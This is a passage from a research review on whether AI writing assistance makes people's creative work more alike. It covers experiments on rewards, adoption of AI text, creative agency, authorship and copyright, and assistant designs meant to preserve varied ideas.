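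Seven embedding models, two rewards and two tasks gave 28 comparisons between texts written with and without AI. The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike in 19 comparisons, with 12 of 14 in the groups rewarded for quality and 7 of 14 in those rewarded for originality. These 19 results aren't independent, because all seven models scored the same texts. In the story experiment, measures based on wording no longer showed extra similarity in the final texts, so the remaining similarity was probably in the style or narrative.

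The AI's first drafts were far more alike than the texts people submitted. This table shows how much higher the average similarity was, measured with one of the embedding models, than among texts by people who wrote alone for the same reward.

| | Originality group | Quality group |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, first AI drafts | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Stories, final texts | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Pitches, first AI drafts | +0.16 | +0.17 |
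| Pitches, final texts | +0.03 | +0.12 |

Story writers removed most of the extra similarity whichever reward they had. On the pitches, the group rewarded for originality removed about four fifths of it, while the group rewarded for quality removed only about a third.

Measured with six of the seven embedding models, AI-assisted pitches were significantly more varied in the originality group than in the quality group. The stories mostly showed the same pattern, but the differences could be due to chance. Even in the originality group, AI-assisted pitches were somewhat more alike than pitches by people who wrote alone.

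The originality reward offset 66% to 79% of AI's effect on the pitches when measured with four general-purpose embedding models, but only 8% and 28% when measured with two models designed to pick up style. All these estimates have wide margins of error. The reward made the style of AI-assisted pitches more varied, but it did the same for pitches people wrote alone, so most of the gap in style between the two groups remained.

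Because Jo and Raghavan assigned AI access and rewards at random, the AI and the rewards caused these differences. But the originality reward combined money, competition and a request to be original. Some people may have written a stranger pitch simply because they were asked to.

An AI judge also scored the originality groups' texts slightly lower for technical quality. The lower scores don't fully explain the extra variety, since pitches with the same quality score were still more varied in the originality group.

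### How much of the AI's text people keep

Jo and Raghavan suggest that the originality reward worked because it led people to keep less of what the AI wrote. They measured adoption by splitting each final text into overlapping sequences of words:

adoption = sequences that came from the AI / all sequences in the text

Suppose the AI writes "our camera captures every moment" and the person submits "this pocket camera captures every birthday". The submitted text contains four three-word sequences, and only "camera captures every" also appears in the AI's version, so adoption is 25%. A sequence doesn't count if the person had already typed it in their request. Jo and Raghavan used three-word sequences for the pitches and ten-word sequences for the stories.

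Most people kept either a lot of the AI's text or very little. For the pitches, median adoption was 67% in the originality group and 87% in the quality group. In the story experiment, texts by people who kept little were generally about as varied as those by people without AI, while texts by people who kept a lot were more alike.

This pattern is not fully consistent across groups and measures. In the originality group, low adopters' stories were 0.025 more similar than unaided stories on the embedding model used in the table, compared with 0.064 for high adopters. In the quality group, the figures were 0.059 and 0.065, so low adoption made almost no difference on that measure, though it did on several others. Splitting the groups also left only about 25 people in each subgroup, so a difference would be easy to miss.

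The adoption results can't establish cause, because people chose how much of the AI's draft to keep. Someone with an unusual plot in mind may reject the draft because it doesn't fit, but they would have written an unusual story anyway. The adoption measure also misses plots that people borrow from the AI and retell in their own words. Jo and Raghavan checked their results with a second measure that recognises close paraphrases, but it wouldn't catch these retellings either.

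In the story experiment, low adopters did use the AI, making nearly three requests each on average and spending about three minutes writing them. They had less experience of writing with AI than high adopters, rating it 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.84. Experience evidently didn't teach people to avoid the AI's usual phrases. But this comparison is also descriptive, and experienced users may have been aiming for something else, such as polished prose.

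### Paying for creativity without paying for difference

In a laboratory experiment in Venice, changing how people were paid had no clear effect on how they used AI (Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*). The researchers asked 360 people, mostly students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could do it just by thinking. Some could use ChatGPT as much as they liked, and others couldn't use it. Four outside raters scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

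The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of three payment schemes. Under the first, people earned €0.60 for each point of their average score. Under the second, the best of four people earned €2.40 per point and the other three earned nothing. Under the third, one person in four won €15 by chance, so writing well brought no extra money.

Access to ChatGPT raised creativity scores by about 0.3 points. The payment scheme made no clear difference to the scores, to how many people used ChatGPT or to how closely their texts matched its answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, this overlap averaged 0.38 for people paid by the point, 0.44 in the competition and 0.46 in the lottery. Compared with the lottery, paying by the point could plausibly have changed the overlap by anything from a 0.19 reduction to a 0.02 increase, so the experiment could have missed a useful reduction.

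This is consistent with the pitch experiment because the two experiments rewarded different things. A rater in Venice read only four texts and couldn't know whether many other students had written something similar. Texts that overlapped more with ChatGPT's answers also tended to score higher, so students who wanted the money had little reason to avoid such overlap. Atzori and colleagues didn't measure how alike different people's texts were, so their experiment is evidence about reliance on AI and not directly about narrowing.

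Some of their other results are descriptive. About a quarter of the people with access to ChatGPT didn't use it, and they scored no higher than people without access. Scores rose with the number of requests up to about eight and then fell, but the fall may be because people who were struggling made more requests. As in Jo and Raghavan's experiments, people who were already frequent AI users relied on it more. People with more books at home relied on it less.

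*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment on decision-making, not creative work, in which two kinds of bonus made people rely less on AI advice. Only the bonus that focused on cases where human judgement was most valuable improved the results.

### Who gains from using AI

Skill may not protect people from generic answers, and experts may have more to lose from them. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes an advertising experiment by Chen and Chan in which experts who had a language model write their advertisements did worse than experts without AI. The model's first drafts seem to have anchored them to generic solutions. Non-experts who used the model as a sounding board wrote better advertisements than non-experts without it and caught up with the experts.

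The non-experts' advertisements also became more like the experts' work. Judged by similarity alone, this would be convergence, but the non-experts may just have learned techniques that the experts already used.

Another kind of skill is noticing whether your own approach is working. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, studied this at a technology consulting firm in China. In August 2023, they randomly gave ChatGPT accounts to about half of 250 employees. About a week later, supervisors who didn't know about the experiment rated all the employees' creativity on a five-point scale. Employees with ChatGPT averaged 4.14 and the others 3.05.

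Outside raters also scored each employee's suggestions for protecting privacy at work. The gains on this measure were much smaller, with novelty averaging 3.11 with ChatGPT and 2.78 without. The outside ratings may be a better guide, because supervisors' ratings rose by more than a point, which is remarkably large for one week.

Sun and colleagues also asked employees how often they planned their work, checked their progress and changed methods that weren't working. Employees who did this a lot said that ChatGPT gave them much better access to useful information and more freedom to switch tasks or take mental breaks. Their ratings of these resources rose by 1.01 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.26 for employees who did this less. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

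Self-monitoring went with larger gains in creativity when outside raters scored novelty, but not when supervisors did the rating. Each extra point of self-monitoring raised the gain in resources by 0.62, and each point of resources went with a supervisor rating 0.23 points higher. Multiplying the two gives an effect through resources of 0.14. The remaining estimate for self-monitoring was −0.17, so the total is about −0.03, or practically zero. The same calculation for the outside raters' novelty scores gives a total of about +0.55.

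The ChatGPT accounts were assigned at random but self-monitoring wasn't, so employees who monitored themselves may have differed in other ways. Employees described their habits after the week with ChatGPT, although those with and without accounts gave similar answers. Nobody measured whether employees' ideas became more alike.

### Which stage a person does

Skill and effort may count for little if a person works at a stage where their ideas don't make it into the finished work. Li and colleagues tested this in an experiment where a person did one kind of work on a story and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. In total, 333 people contributed to 427 story versions. Li and colleagues scored diversity as 1 minus a story's average similarity to others written from the same prompt with the same division of labour. Across all versions, the score averaged 0.53 when people did everything and 0.19 when the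 AI did.

| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planned the story | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewed the drafts | 0.21 |
| Revised the drafts | 0.40 |

Reviewing added almost no variety. This may be because the AI didn't have to follow a reviewer's comments, and tended to reword stories when it revised them. When Li and colleagues had another language model classify the revisions in the all-human and all-AI stories, 44% of the AI's changes were paraphrases. People more often removed parts of a story or gave them a new role. In one all-human chain, the first draft was about a young man sleeping on a bench, and the next person turned this into an AI's first conscious experience. Two all-AI chains given the same prompt both produced a story about a researcher who sees a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

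First drafts were about equally varied whether a person had written the plan or the draft. After two rounds of AI revision, diversity had fallen by 0.04 for stories with human plans and by 0.08 for those with human drafts. Human plans may have preserved more diversity because the AI keeps the events of a story while changing the sentences. No single human role made the stories as diverse as the all-human ones.

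Li and colleagues recruited people for each arrangement separately instead of assigning them at random, so these differences may not be effects of the arrangements themselves. The roles also differed in more than the kind of work, because two people reviewed or revised each story while only one planned or drafted it, and the revisers made the final changes. Revised stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four, 4.54 out of 7, but the difference from the all-AI stories wasn't statistically clear.

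The experiment's settings probably made the AI more repetitive than usual. Li and colleagues used an old model at a low temperature, with the same random seed each time. When they raised the temperature and used different seeds, the all-AI stories became more varied, but still less so than the all-human ones.

### Would more effort be enough?

If AI narrows people's work mainly because they make little effort for weak rewards, then better rewards should remove the effect. The pitch experiment partly supports this, since the originality reward closed most of the gap on several measures. Some narrowing may remain because even hard-working people are using the same tool.

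Jo and Raghavan's story writers don't seem to have rushed when they used AI. Those with AI wrote for an average of 18.6 minutes, compared with 20.6 for those without it. They had also planned their stories before seeing any AI text, yet their stories were more alike on most embedding measures. The kind of effort may matter more than the amount. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50% more time on their requests to the AI than those in the quality group, but their stories weren't clearly more varied. Pitch writers in the originality group put little extra work into their requests, yet their pitches became much more varied, probably through their own edits. These comparisons are descriptive, and a pitch with a fixed list of features leaves less room for variety to begin with.

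Jo and Raghavan suggest that competition for university places may push applicants to stand out. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as mainly AI-written, even though the programme banned AI. In the two previous cycles, each such essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants.

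So high stakes alone don't stop people from adopting AI text. But applicants may not have known about the penalty, and AI improved their writing, especially its grammar and clarity. International applicants, who may have had more to gain, used it much more than domestic ones (69% compared with 39%). The detector also counts essays that a person wrote and AI then rewrote, so many of the essays it flagged may have told the applicant's own story. Isley and colleagues didn't measure how alike the essays were.

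Even people who badly want to be original may not know what to avoid. In the story experiment, many of the AI's first drafts began with "I woke up", but each writer saw only their own. A bonus doesn't tell people what the AI is giving everyone else. In the car-tyre experiment, a list of common uses to avoid helped the students.

The originality reward may therefore have fallen short because the bonus was too small or because people couldn't tell which ideas were common. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the size of the bonus and, independently, showing some writers what the AI had given other people.

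## Creative agency and who directs the search

Creative agency is a person's control over which possibilities they explore, choose and develop. A writer who lets an AI decide which ideas she considers gives up part of that control, even if she is working hard to earn a bonus for originality. People can have creative agency at some stages but not others. Someone who asks a chatbot for a plot and then writes the novel alone has developed the idea but left the exploring to the chatbot.

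*MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) reviews 172 papers on people and AI creating things together, and similarly defines control as the power to determine, initiate and direct the process. Under this definition, a chatbot that offers ideas before anyone asks has taken some control by initiating part of the process.

Creative agency is easy to confuse with legal authorship, effort, originality, or the feeling that a work is one's own. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, distinguish that feeling from feeling in control of one's actions and their outcomes, and from being willing to claim public credit for the work. None of these feelings proves that a person was in control.

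### Four test cases

| | Explores | Chooses | Develops | Legal author in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writer picks one of seven AI plots and writes the book | Hardly | Yes, from seven | Yes | Yes, of her own text |
| A photographer picks one of a thousand frames | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A novelist rejects every AI suggestion, but the first one steers her | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An editor directs an AI through twenty revisions | It depends | Yes | Through instructions | Probably not, for the AI's text |

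The writer with seven plots may produce a very original book if one of the plots is strange, although she didn't find the strange idea herself. She is the legal author of her sentences because copyright protects how she tells the story, not the bare idea. If she published the AI's outline unchanged, she would have no copyright in it. The law firm Jones Day (2025) summarises the US Copyright Office's view that selecting a single output is not itself a creative act.

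The photographer also selects, but she shaped the set she chose from by deciding where to stand and what to point the camera at. This needn't take much effort, since a camera can shoot a thousand frames in a few minutes, and the best one may be a lucky shot of a gull crossing the sun. She is still the author if the shot was lucky. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the U.S. Copyright Office looks at "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". Her picture may still be unoriginal if all the other tourists on the beach took the same one.

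A chatbot can influence where a writer searches for ideas even if she keeps nothing it wrote. Suppose its first suggestion to a novelist is a plot about a family secret. She dislikes it, but she keeps thinking about families and eventually writes about a different secret. She does all the work, is the legal author and feels that the book is hers. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) cites research showing that AI options can affect what writers consider as well as what they write. A remark from a friend could have had the same effect, so influence alone doesn't remove her agency. But she has lost some control if she would otherwise have searched more widely and would have wanted to.

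The editor resembles Jason Allen, who used 624 prompts to make an image with Midjourney. Bloomberg Law's *Artist Sues for Copyright Protection After Using 624 AI Prompts* (2024) reports that the Copyright Office refused to register the image for lack of human authorship. Allen sued, arguing that using AI is no different from using a camera (Mondaq). The Office's general position is that someone who keeps revising prompts is "re-rolling" the dice (quoted in the National Law Review). The case was still pending in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

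An editor directs the search if she has a particular book in mind and each instruction brings the text closer to it. If she only asks for another version until one seems good enough, she has little control, however many revisions she requests and however much effort she makes. Twenty choices between two versions could in principle lead to more than a million different results (2²⁰), but only if the versions really differ.

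Feelings of ownership are no better a guide to who directed the search. In *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* (2024), one student felt some ownership of an essay because they had written the prompts, and another because ChatGPT isn't an author who could claim credit. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) notes that people can also feel a text is less theirs even when they asked for it and made the final decisions. In Wang and Pushkarna's study of eight people, one participant chose between AI options at every step and "definitely felt no ownership" of the result.

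### Do direct answers reduce agency?

The argument that AI-generated answers narrow human creativity has three premises: exploring options is part of authorship, a finished answer ends the exploring early, and people don't notice that it has ended early. If all three are true, people who ask for direct answers lose control over their work without having agreed to it.

Exploring alternatives might be part of authorship. For example, two writers could finish with the same ending, though one tried ten endings and can explain why she dropped the other nine, while the other took the first ending a chatbot gave her. *Constella* (2025) uses the phrase "the dearth of the author" to describe what happens when AI produces a lot of text and the writer makes few decisions.

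One objection is that selecting is itself creative. According to the law firm Schwabe, some people told the Copyright Office that choosing the output closest to one's vision shows enough judgement to deserve protection. The Office rejected this for a single output, but it accepts that people can own a creative selection or arrangement of AI material, as Publishers Weekly reports. *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei, Brewis and colleagues, 2025) cites the view that even leaving AI text unedited can reflect a considered judgement. Writers have also long borrowed plots. Shakespeare took much of *Macbeth* from a chronicle and is still considered its author.

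These examples show that people can be authors without exploring every part of a work themselves. But someone who only selects from a list can't choose an idea that isn't on it, so her control depends on who made the list and how varied it is.

People may also have good reasons to delegate. A novelist who lets a chatbot name her minor characters so she can spend the afternoon on the ending is directing her own search, because she has decided which part deserves her time. Delegating the central plot works less well, because she may not realise how many later decisions she is handing over.

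Some evidence supports the claim that a finished answer cuts exploration short. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, cites research in which people settled early on the kinds of solution an AI showed them first and were reluctant to challenge a good first answer. One could reply that every search has to stop somewhere, and that finding a good idea is a sensible reason to stop.

A made-up example shows that both sides can be right. Suppose ideas are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and thinking of another one takes effort worth 5 points. For someone who already has an idea of quality q, one more attempt improves on it by an average of

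(100 − q)² / 200

A person working alone should continue until she has an idea worth at least 68 or so, because until then another attempt gains more on average than the 5 points of effort it takes. On average she will need about three ideas, and the one she keeps will be worth 84. If a chatbot immediately gives her an idea worth 70, another attempt would gain only 4.5 points on average, so she should stop. After subtracting the effort, she is slightly better off with the chatbot (70 compared with 68), but her final idea is worse and she has explored nothing herself.

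A direct answer from AI can start a search for ideas, as unusual examples sometimes do. The claim that AI-generated answers narrow creativity is therefore true of only some uses. It is most plausible when people ask for an answer before they have any ideas of their own.

The claim that people don't notice is partly wrong. Mikeda reports that in Anderson and colleagues' experiment, people took 48% of the responsibility for ideas they had with ChatGPT, compared with 64% in the comparison condition, so they evidently knew that the AI had contributed. The claim is more convincing for ideas they never reached, which are much harder to know about. People who work alone can't list the ideas they missed either, but their blind spots differ more from person to person.

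### How people experience the work

Mei and colleagues compared people's performance on a task with how they felt about it. They asked 225 students at UK universities to spend up to ten minutes describing uses for a printer that can print anything in the year 2097. They told a random subset to use ChatGPT and the rest not to. Before and after the task, the students rated creative writing for value, enjoyment, difficulty and effort on five-point scales.

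Students with ChatGPT generally listed more uses in more categories, made fewer errors and finished sooner. They also found the work easier, but their ratings of its enjoyment and value fell, while those of students without ChatGPT hardly changed. Native English speakers who had used ChatGPT before were an exception, with no clear change in either rating. But there were only 53 of them, so the study could have missed a fall of about half a point in enjoyment. In two of the other three groups, some of the changes in enjoyment weren't statistically significant either.

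The performance scores are a poor measure of creative agency. About 27% of the students told to use ChatGPT relied on it entirely. They directed the work least but scored highest of all on this task, above those who discussed their ideas with it back and forth. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so this comparison can't show that relying on it entirely caused the higher scores.

Mei and colleagues also report that ChatGPT users produced a wider range of ideas as a group. The published totals are hard to interpret because they include 635 categories but only 442 uses, even though the paper's definitions allow several uses to share a category.

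The lower enjoyment may have come from losing control, but the students didn't rate how much control they had. They also had other reasons to enjoy the task less. Researchers had required them to use a tool that many considered morally doubtful for creative writing. Someone who chooses to use ChatGPT might feel differently.

*When AI Sparks Less* (Endres, Schöttl and Baisch, 2026), a smaller experiment with 82 people, found a similar split between effects on the work and effects on the person. Using generative AI reduced people's motivation to do the task for its own sake, while their ratings of their own performance stayed the same. The paper also reports a reduction in skills, but its title and conclusions refer to how people perceived their abilities. People may reasonably have concluded that the AI deserved some of the credit.

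### Who wrote the essay?

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of ownership and one of the smallest. The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with web search or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each essay, while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Afterwards, interviewers asked participants how much of the essay was theirs.

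| People who said the essay was fully their own, out of 18 | ChatGPT | Web search | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Second session | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Third session | 12 | 17 | 18 |

The gap between ChatGPT and no tools in the third session is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02 on a simple test of these counts). The comparison with web search is less clear. In the first session, fewer search users than ChatGPT users claimed full ownership, though only ChatGPT users ever claimed no ownership. The published answers for that session also omit three ChatGPT users and five search users.

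None of the 18 ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from their first essay, while 15 search users and 16 people without tools could. By the third session, when they knew they would be asked, 12 of the ChatGPT users could quote correctly.

*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) argues that the interviews measured perceived authorship, not agency. People who said that half an essay was ChatGPT's may have been accurately describing who wrote it. On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, the researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate finding ideas from writing. A student who only had ChatGPT phrase her argument could therefore give the same answer as one who got the argument from ChatGPT.

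Stanković and colleagues also calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people, and they criticise unclear statistics in the brain analysis. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which nine former ChatGPT users wrote without it. Eight of the nine claimed full ownership of their essays. Kosmyna and colleagues found that connections between the former users' brain regions were stronger than in the no-tools group's first session but weaker than at that group's later peaks. The shortfall from those peaks could be a carry-over effect of ChatGPT or a result of missed practice, since the no-tools group had already written three essays unaided, but nine people provide only weak evidence for either explanation.

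### Judging one's own originality

Mikeda proposes that regular AI use changes which parts of their own thinking people monitor, and that this explains how they can be satisfied with their AI-assisted work while it grows more alike.

| What people monitor | What Mikeda expects from regular AI use |
|---|---|
| What they want before they start | Often skipped |
| Which alternatives they should explore | Reduced |
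| What the AI can do and how it will respond | Strengthened |
| How to steer and polish the text | Strengthened |
| Whether other people would produce the same thing | Neglected |
| What they have learned for next time | Often skipped |

A user who rewords a request sees at once whether the answer improves, so she gets better at making requests. She gets no such feedback on originality, so she can become very skilled at getting polished text while rarely asking whether other people would get the same text. She has more control over developing an idea but less over which ideas she explores.

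Mikeda considers the simpler explanation that models give everyone similar answers, and replies that this doesn't explain why people fail to avoid those answers. But people may fail because they don't know what others are writing, like Jo and Raghavan's story writers, who saw only their own AI drafts. People working without AI can't see what everyone else is writing either, so researchers would first need to show that these people judge originality better than AI users do.

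The evidence behind the proposal is also indirect. Mikeda writes that people in Moon, Green and Kushlev's research often didn't realise their essays were converging, but that research compared essays by people with essays by GPT-4. Mikeda relies partly on the small brain study for the claim that people skip reflection. Sun and colleagues measured self-monitoring at work, but they asked about planning and changing methods, not judging originality.

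Mikeda presents this as a theory that still needs testing, and suggests measuring these habits before and after a long period of AI use. Researchers could ask people to guess how many others would have the same idea, then compare the guesses with the real numbers. The theory would gain support if regular AI users became worse at guessing than people who worked without AI. If both groups guessed equally badly but chose more unusual ideas once they saw the real numbers, the problem would be missing information.

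## Designing AI assistance that preserves independent search

A chatbot could help people be original by showing them which ideas are common, offering more varied ideas, or leaving more of the thinking to them. These designs target different problems, and researchers have tested several of them only on text that models wrote by themselves.

| Design | Problem it targets | What researchers tested |
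|---|---|---|
| Asking for several answers with probabilities | A single answer is usually a typical one | Model output, with some human ratings |
| Varied personas | Everyone's ideas come from the same distribution | Model output, then stories by 97 people |
| Separate directions for parallel requests | Independent answers return to the same few themes | Model output |
| Prompts against fixation | The model repeats familiar kinds of solution | Model output |
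| Own ideas before AI | The AI's idea becomes the starting point | 60 people |
| Questions instead of rewrites | The person stops developing the idea | 486 people, then 640 |
| A map of common answers | People can't see what others receive | Model output, and 16 people who rated finished texts |

Tests on model output can show that a chatbot offers more varied ideas, but not which of those ideas people would keep or whether they would come up with more of their own.

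### More varied answers from the model

The easiest thing to change is the request. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called Verbalized Sampling, in which a user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The user can also ask for only unlikely jokes, such as those with a probability below 10%. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, while asking for several with their probabilities produces a range closer to that in the model's original training data.

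Asking for several poems, stories or jokes at once made them 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time, and raised scores in a human evaluation by 25.7%. Lower probability limits gave more variety, and larger models benefited more than smaller ones.

Asking for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all possible answers. In one comparison on simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o found 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% with Verbalized Sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. Zhang and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling had an advantage over plain lists in creative writing, so the benefit may depend on the task.

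The result also depends on how people choose from the list. In the earlier example with three café names, a request that completely undid the effect of preference training would cut the chance of a shared name from 64% back to 38% only if the owners picked at random according to the stated probabilities. If both picked the most likely name, they would both get Name A.

Designers could also give different users different versions of the AI. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) had a model invent ten characters by combining traits such as cultural background, hobbies and thinking style. They then asked GPT-4o for story plots that each character would write, all set on another planet, and kept 30 per character. In one plot for Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, people learn an alien language through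 inflatable balloon animals.

On a scale where 100 means identical, plots for different characters had an average similarity of 82.9, and plots for the same character 87.4. Thirty plots from Doshi and Hauser's original request scored 91.0. The characters may not fully explain the lower similarity, because the original request went to an older model, GPT-4, in 30 separate chats. Each character's plots came from a single long list, where a model can more easily avoid repeating itself.

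Wan and Kalman then asked people to write eight-sentence stories. Of the 97 people in the final sample, 32 had no AI, 33 could request one plot chosen at random from the 300, and 32 could request up to five. On Doshi and Hauser's measure, the stories were 0.49 points less similar with one plot than without AI, and 0.36 points less similar with up to five. Both differences could be due to chance. Doshi and Hauser had found that similarity increased by 0.87 and 0.72 points.

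The experiment had only a 55% chance of detecting effects of the size it observed, so it can't establish that varied plots make stories more diverse than having no AI. One statistical model suggested that they did for the one-plot group, but a more conservative test didn't. The evidence against a large loss of variety is stronger. The published p-values suggest a plausible range for the one-plot group from about 1.4 points less similar to 0.4 points more similar than stories written without AI. That range excludes an increase in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's.

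Wan and Kalman's experiment had no group that received ordinary AI plots, so the contrast between the two experiments could come from differences in the participants, the model or the topics. They also analysed only similarity and wording, so their results don't show whether writers kept the gains in novelty and usefulness that readers had noticed in the original experiment.

A single user may also want a wide range of ideas to choose from. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) first have the model propose five broad directions for a task. They then send 30 separate requests for each direction, each for a response that stands out from others the model might give. These requests don't include the model's earlier ideas, so those ideas can't anchor later ones, and all the requests can run at once.

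Ibrahim and colleagues tried this method with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on short stories, uses for objects and slogans. The average cosine distance between ideas was higher than with 150 plain requests, by 0.17, 0.25 and 0.13 respectively. On a measure of how evenly ideas spread over themes, seven or eight ideas from this method matched 150 from plain requests.

Asking for ideas that stand out, without the five directions, added only 0.04 to 0.06 to the distance but used just 10% more tokens. The full method used 61% more tokens with GPT-5.4. Showing the model some earlier ideas and asking for something different gave about the same variety, at 3.7 times the cost of plain requests.

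The ideas also scored well on automatic measures of quality, but nobody used them to make anything. All 150 ideas in a set shared one plan. If the model proposes roughly the same five directions to every user, each person will see a wider range of ideas, but the group will still search the same five areas.

A prompt can also target fixation directly. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave five models 25 prompts for design problems such as an irrigation system or ways to promote diversity at a university. Most of the prompts followed established creativity methods. One approach designed for AI has the model list ideas, sort them into categories and then look outside those categories. The structured prompts generally led to more novel ideas than two plain prompts did. But short prompts that asked for "wild" or "unconventional" ideas tended to do better than elaborate ones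 based on methods such as SCAMPER.

Different models still gave similar answers, many of them about digital technology. Answers could be both novel and similar because Carichon and colleagues measured novelty as distance from the ideas that plain prompts produce. If every café owner who asks for a wild name gets one about an octopus, the names will all count as novel but still be alike. Similarly, when the researchers added a surprising adjective to a problem, the ideas within each list moved further from the usual ones but closer to each other.

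### Writing ideas before seeing the AI's

People who write down some ideas before seeing the AI's can start from their own instead. *Timing Matters* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people wrote ideas in support of a claim, such as "daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain health conditions." Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own.

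| | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Sense of control (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Average time | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |

The difference in the number of ideas could be due to chance (p = 0.063), but the differences in overlap, control and ownership probably are not. People who had AI from the start also lost some confidence in their creativity during the task, while the others didn't.

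The overlap score needs some care because it grows with the number of AI ideas a person received. For each idea a person submitted, Qin and colleagues squared its similarity to every AI idea that person had received, added the squares and took the square root. If every similarity is 0.3, the score is 0.6 for someone who received four AI ideas and 0.9 for someone who received nine. People with GPT-4 from the start may just have asked for more ideas. The other group also wrote at least three ideas before seeing any from the AI, so less overlap was almost guaranteed if they kept those ideas.

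In Qin and colleagues' study, writing ideas before using AI didn't make each person's list more varied. Lists were slightly more varied when people had AI from the start, although this could easily be chance (p = 0.189). The study didn't compare ideas between people, but Jo and Raghavan did, and found that story writers' work still became more alike when they planned first. People who think first may still abandon their own ideas when AI offers a polished one.

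### Questions, tips and rewrites

Once someone has an idea, an AI can develop it for them or help them develop it. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) compared these options in a study of 486 people in the UK, who looked for new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and speakers.

One group worked alone, and another could chat freely with GPT-4.1. In the rewriting group, people wrote an idea of up to ten words and the model turned it into a finished idea they could edit. In the tips group, the model provided three alternatives and then three ways to develop the idea. In the question group, the model provided facts about car technology and analogies from other fields, then questions about the idea the person had chosen. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the results.

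| | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1 to 7) | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Tips | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Diversity here is the cosine distance between an idea and the average of the group's other ideas. Rewriting led to the highest average quality and the least diversity. Questions led to better ideas than working alone and more diverse ideas than rewriting. People also felt more ownership with questions than with rewriting or free chat, but less than when working alone.

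However, questions didn't lead to more diverse ideas than free chat. Maier and colleagues think this may be partly because some people who chatted freely came up with ideas that didn't fit the task. Free chat didn't improve quality, so of the two groups, only the question group combined quality with diversity.

The researchers read 20 conversations from each AI group to see how people had worked. In the rewriting group, 90% of people accepted the model's version without developing it. In the tips group, a quarter added nothing and just over half made only minor additions. Everyone in the question group developed their idea substantially, and 40% also added something new.

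One person in the question group started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. After the model mentioned that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the idea became a way to detect threats and protect people. A fact, rather than a question, prompted this change. The experiment tested facts, analogies and questions together, so it can't separate their effects. It is also unclear who came up with the alternative ideas in this group, since the paper attributes them to the model in one passage and to the participants in another.

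In a second experiment, 640 people invented a product for British university students that would cost less than £40. Questions again led to better ideas than working alone, and to more varied ideas than a single rewrite (d = 0.39). This time, the tips group's ideas were much more varied than the rewriting group's (d = 1.04). The question group's ideas were less varied than those from free chat (d = −0.48).

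Maier and colleagues suggest that tips inspired people more in the second task because that task first required them to find a real need that a product could meet. The second experiment also tested a version where the model rewrote ideas in several steps and people chose between suggestions. Those ideas were about as varied as the question group's, but people felt far less ownership of them. In both experiments, a one-step rewrite narrowed ideas more than questions did, but the ranking of questions, tips and free chat changed with the task.

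### When guidance becomes restrictive

These results seem to conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, who found that strategies and hints lowered people's later unassisted scores, while direct answers had no clear effect. But Maier and colleagues measured only ideas that people developed while they still had the AI. Their question group might also have done worse on a new task without it.

The guidance also differed. Kumar and colleagues showed people prepared material that didn't change with what they wrote, so someone who had just thought of turning a tyre into a swing still saw the same seven strategies. In the car experiment, people had an idea before the AI helped them, and the questions were about one they had chosen. Maier and colleagues add that an open question leaves room for interpretation, while a fully worked-out suggestion leaves little to explore.

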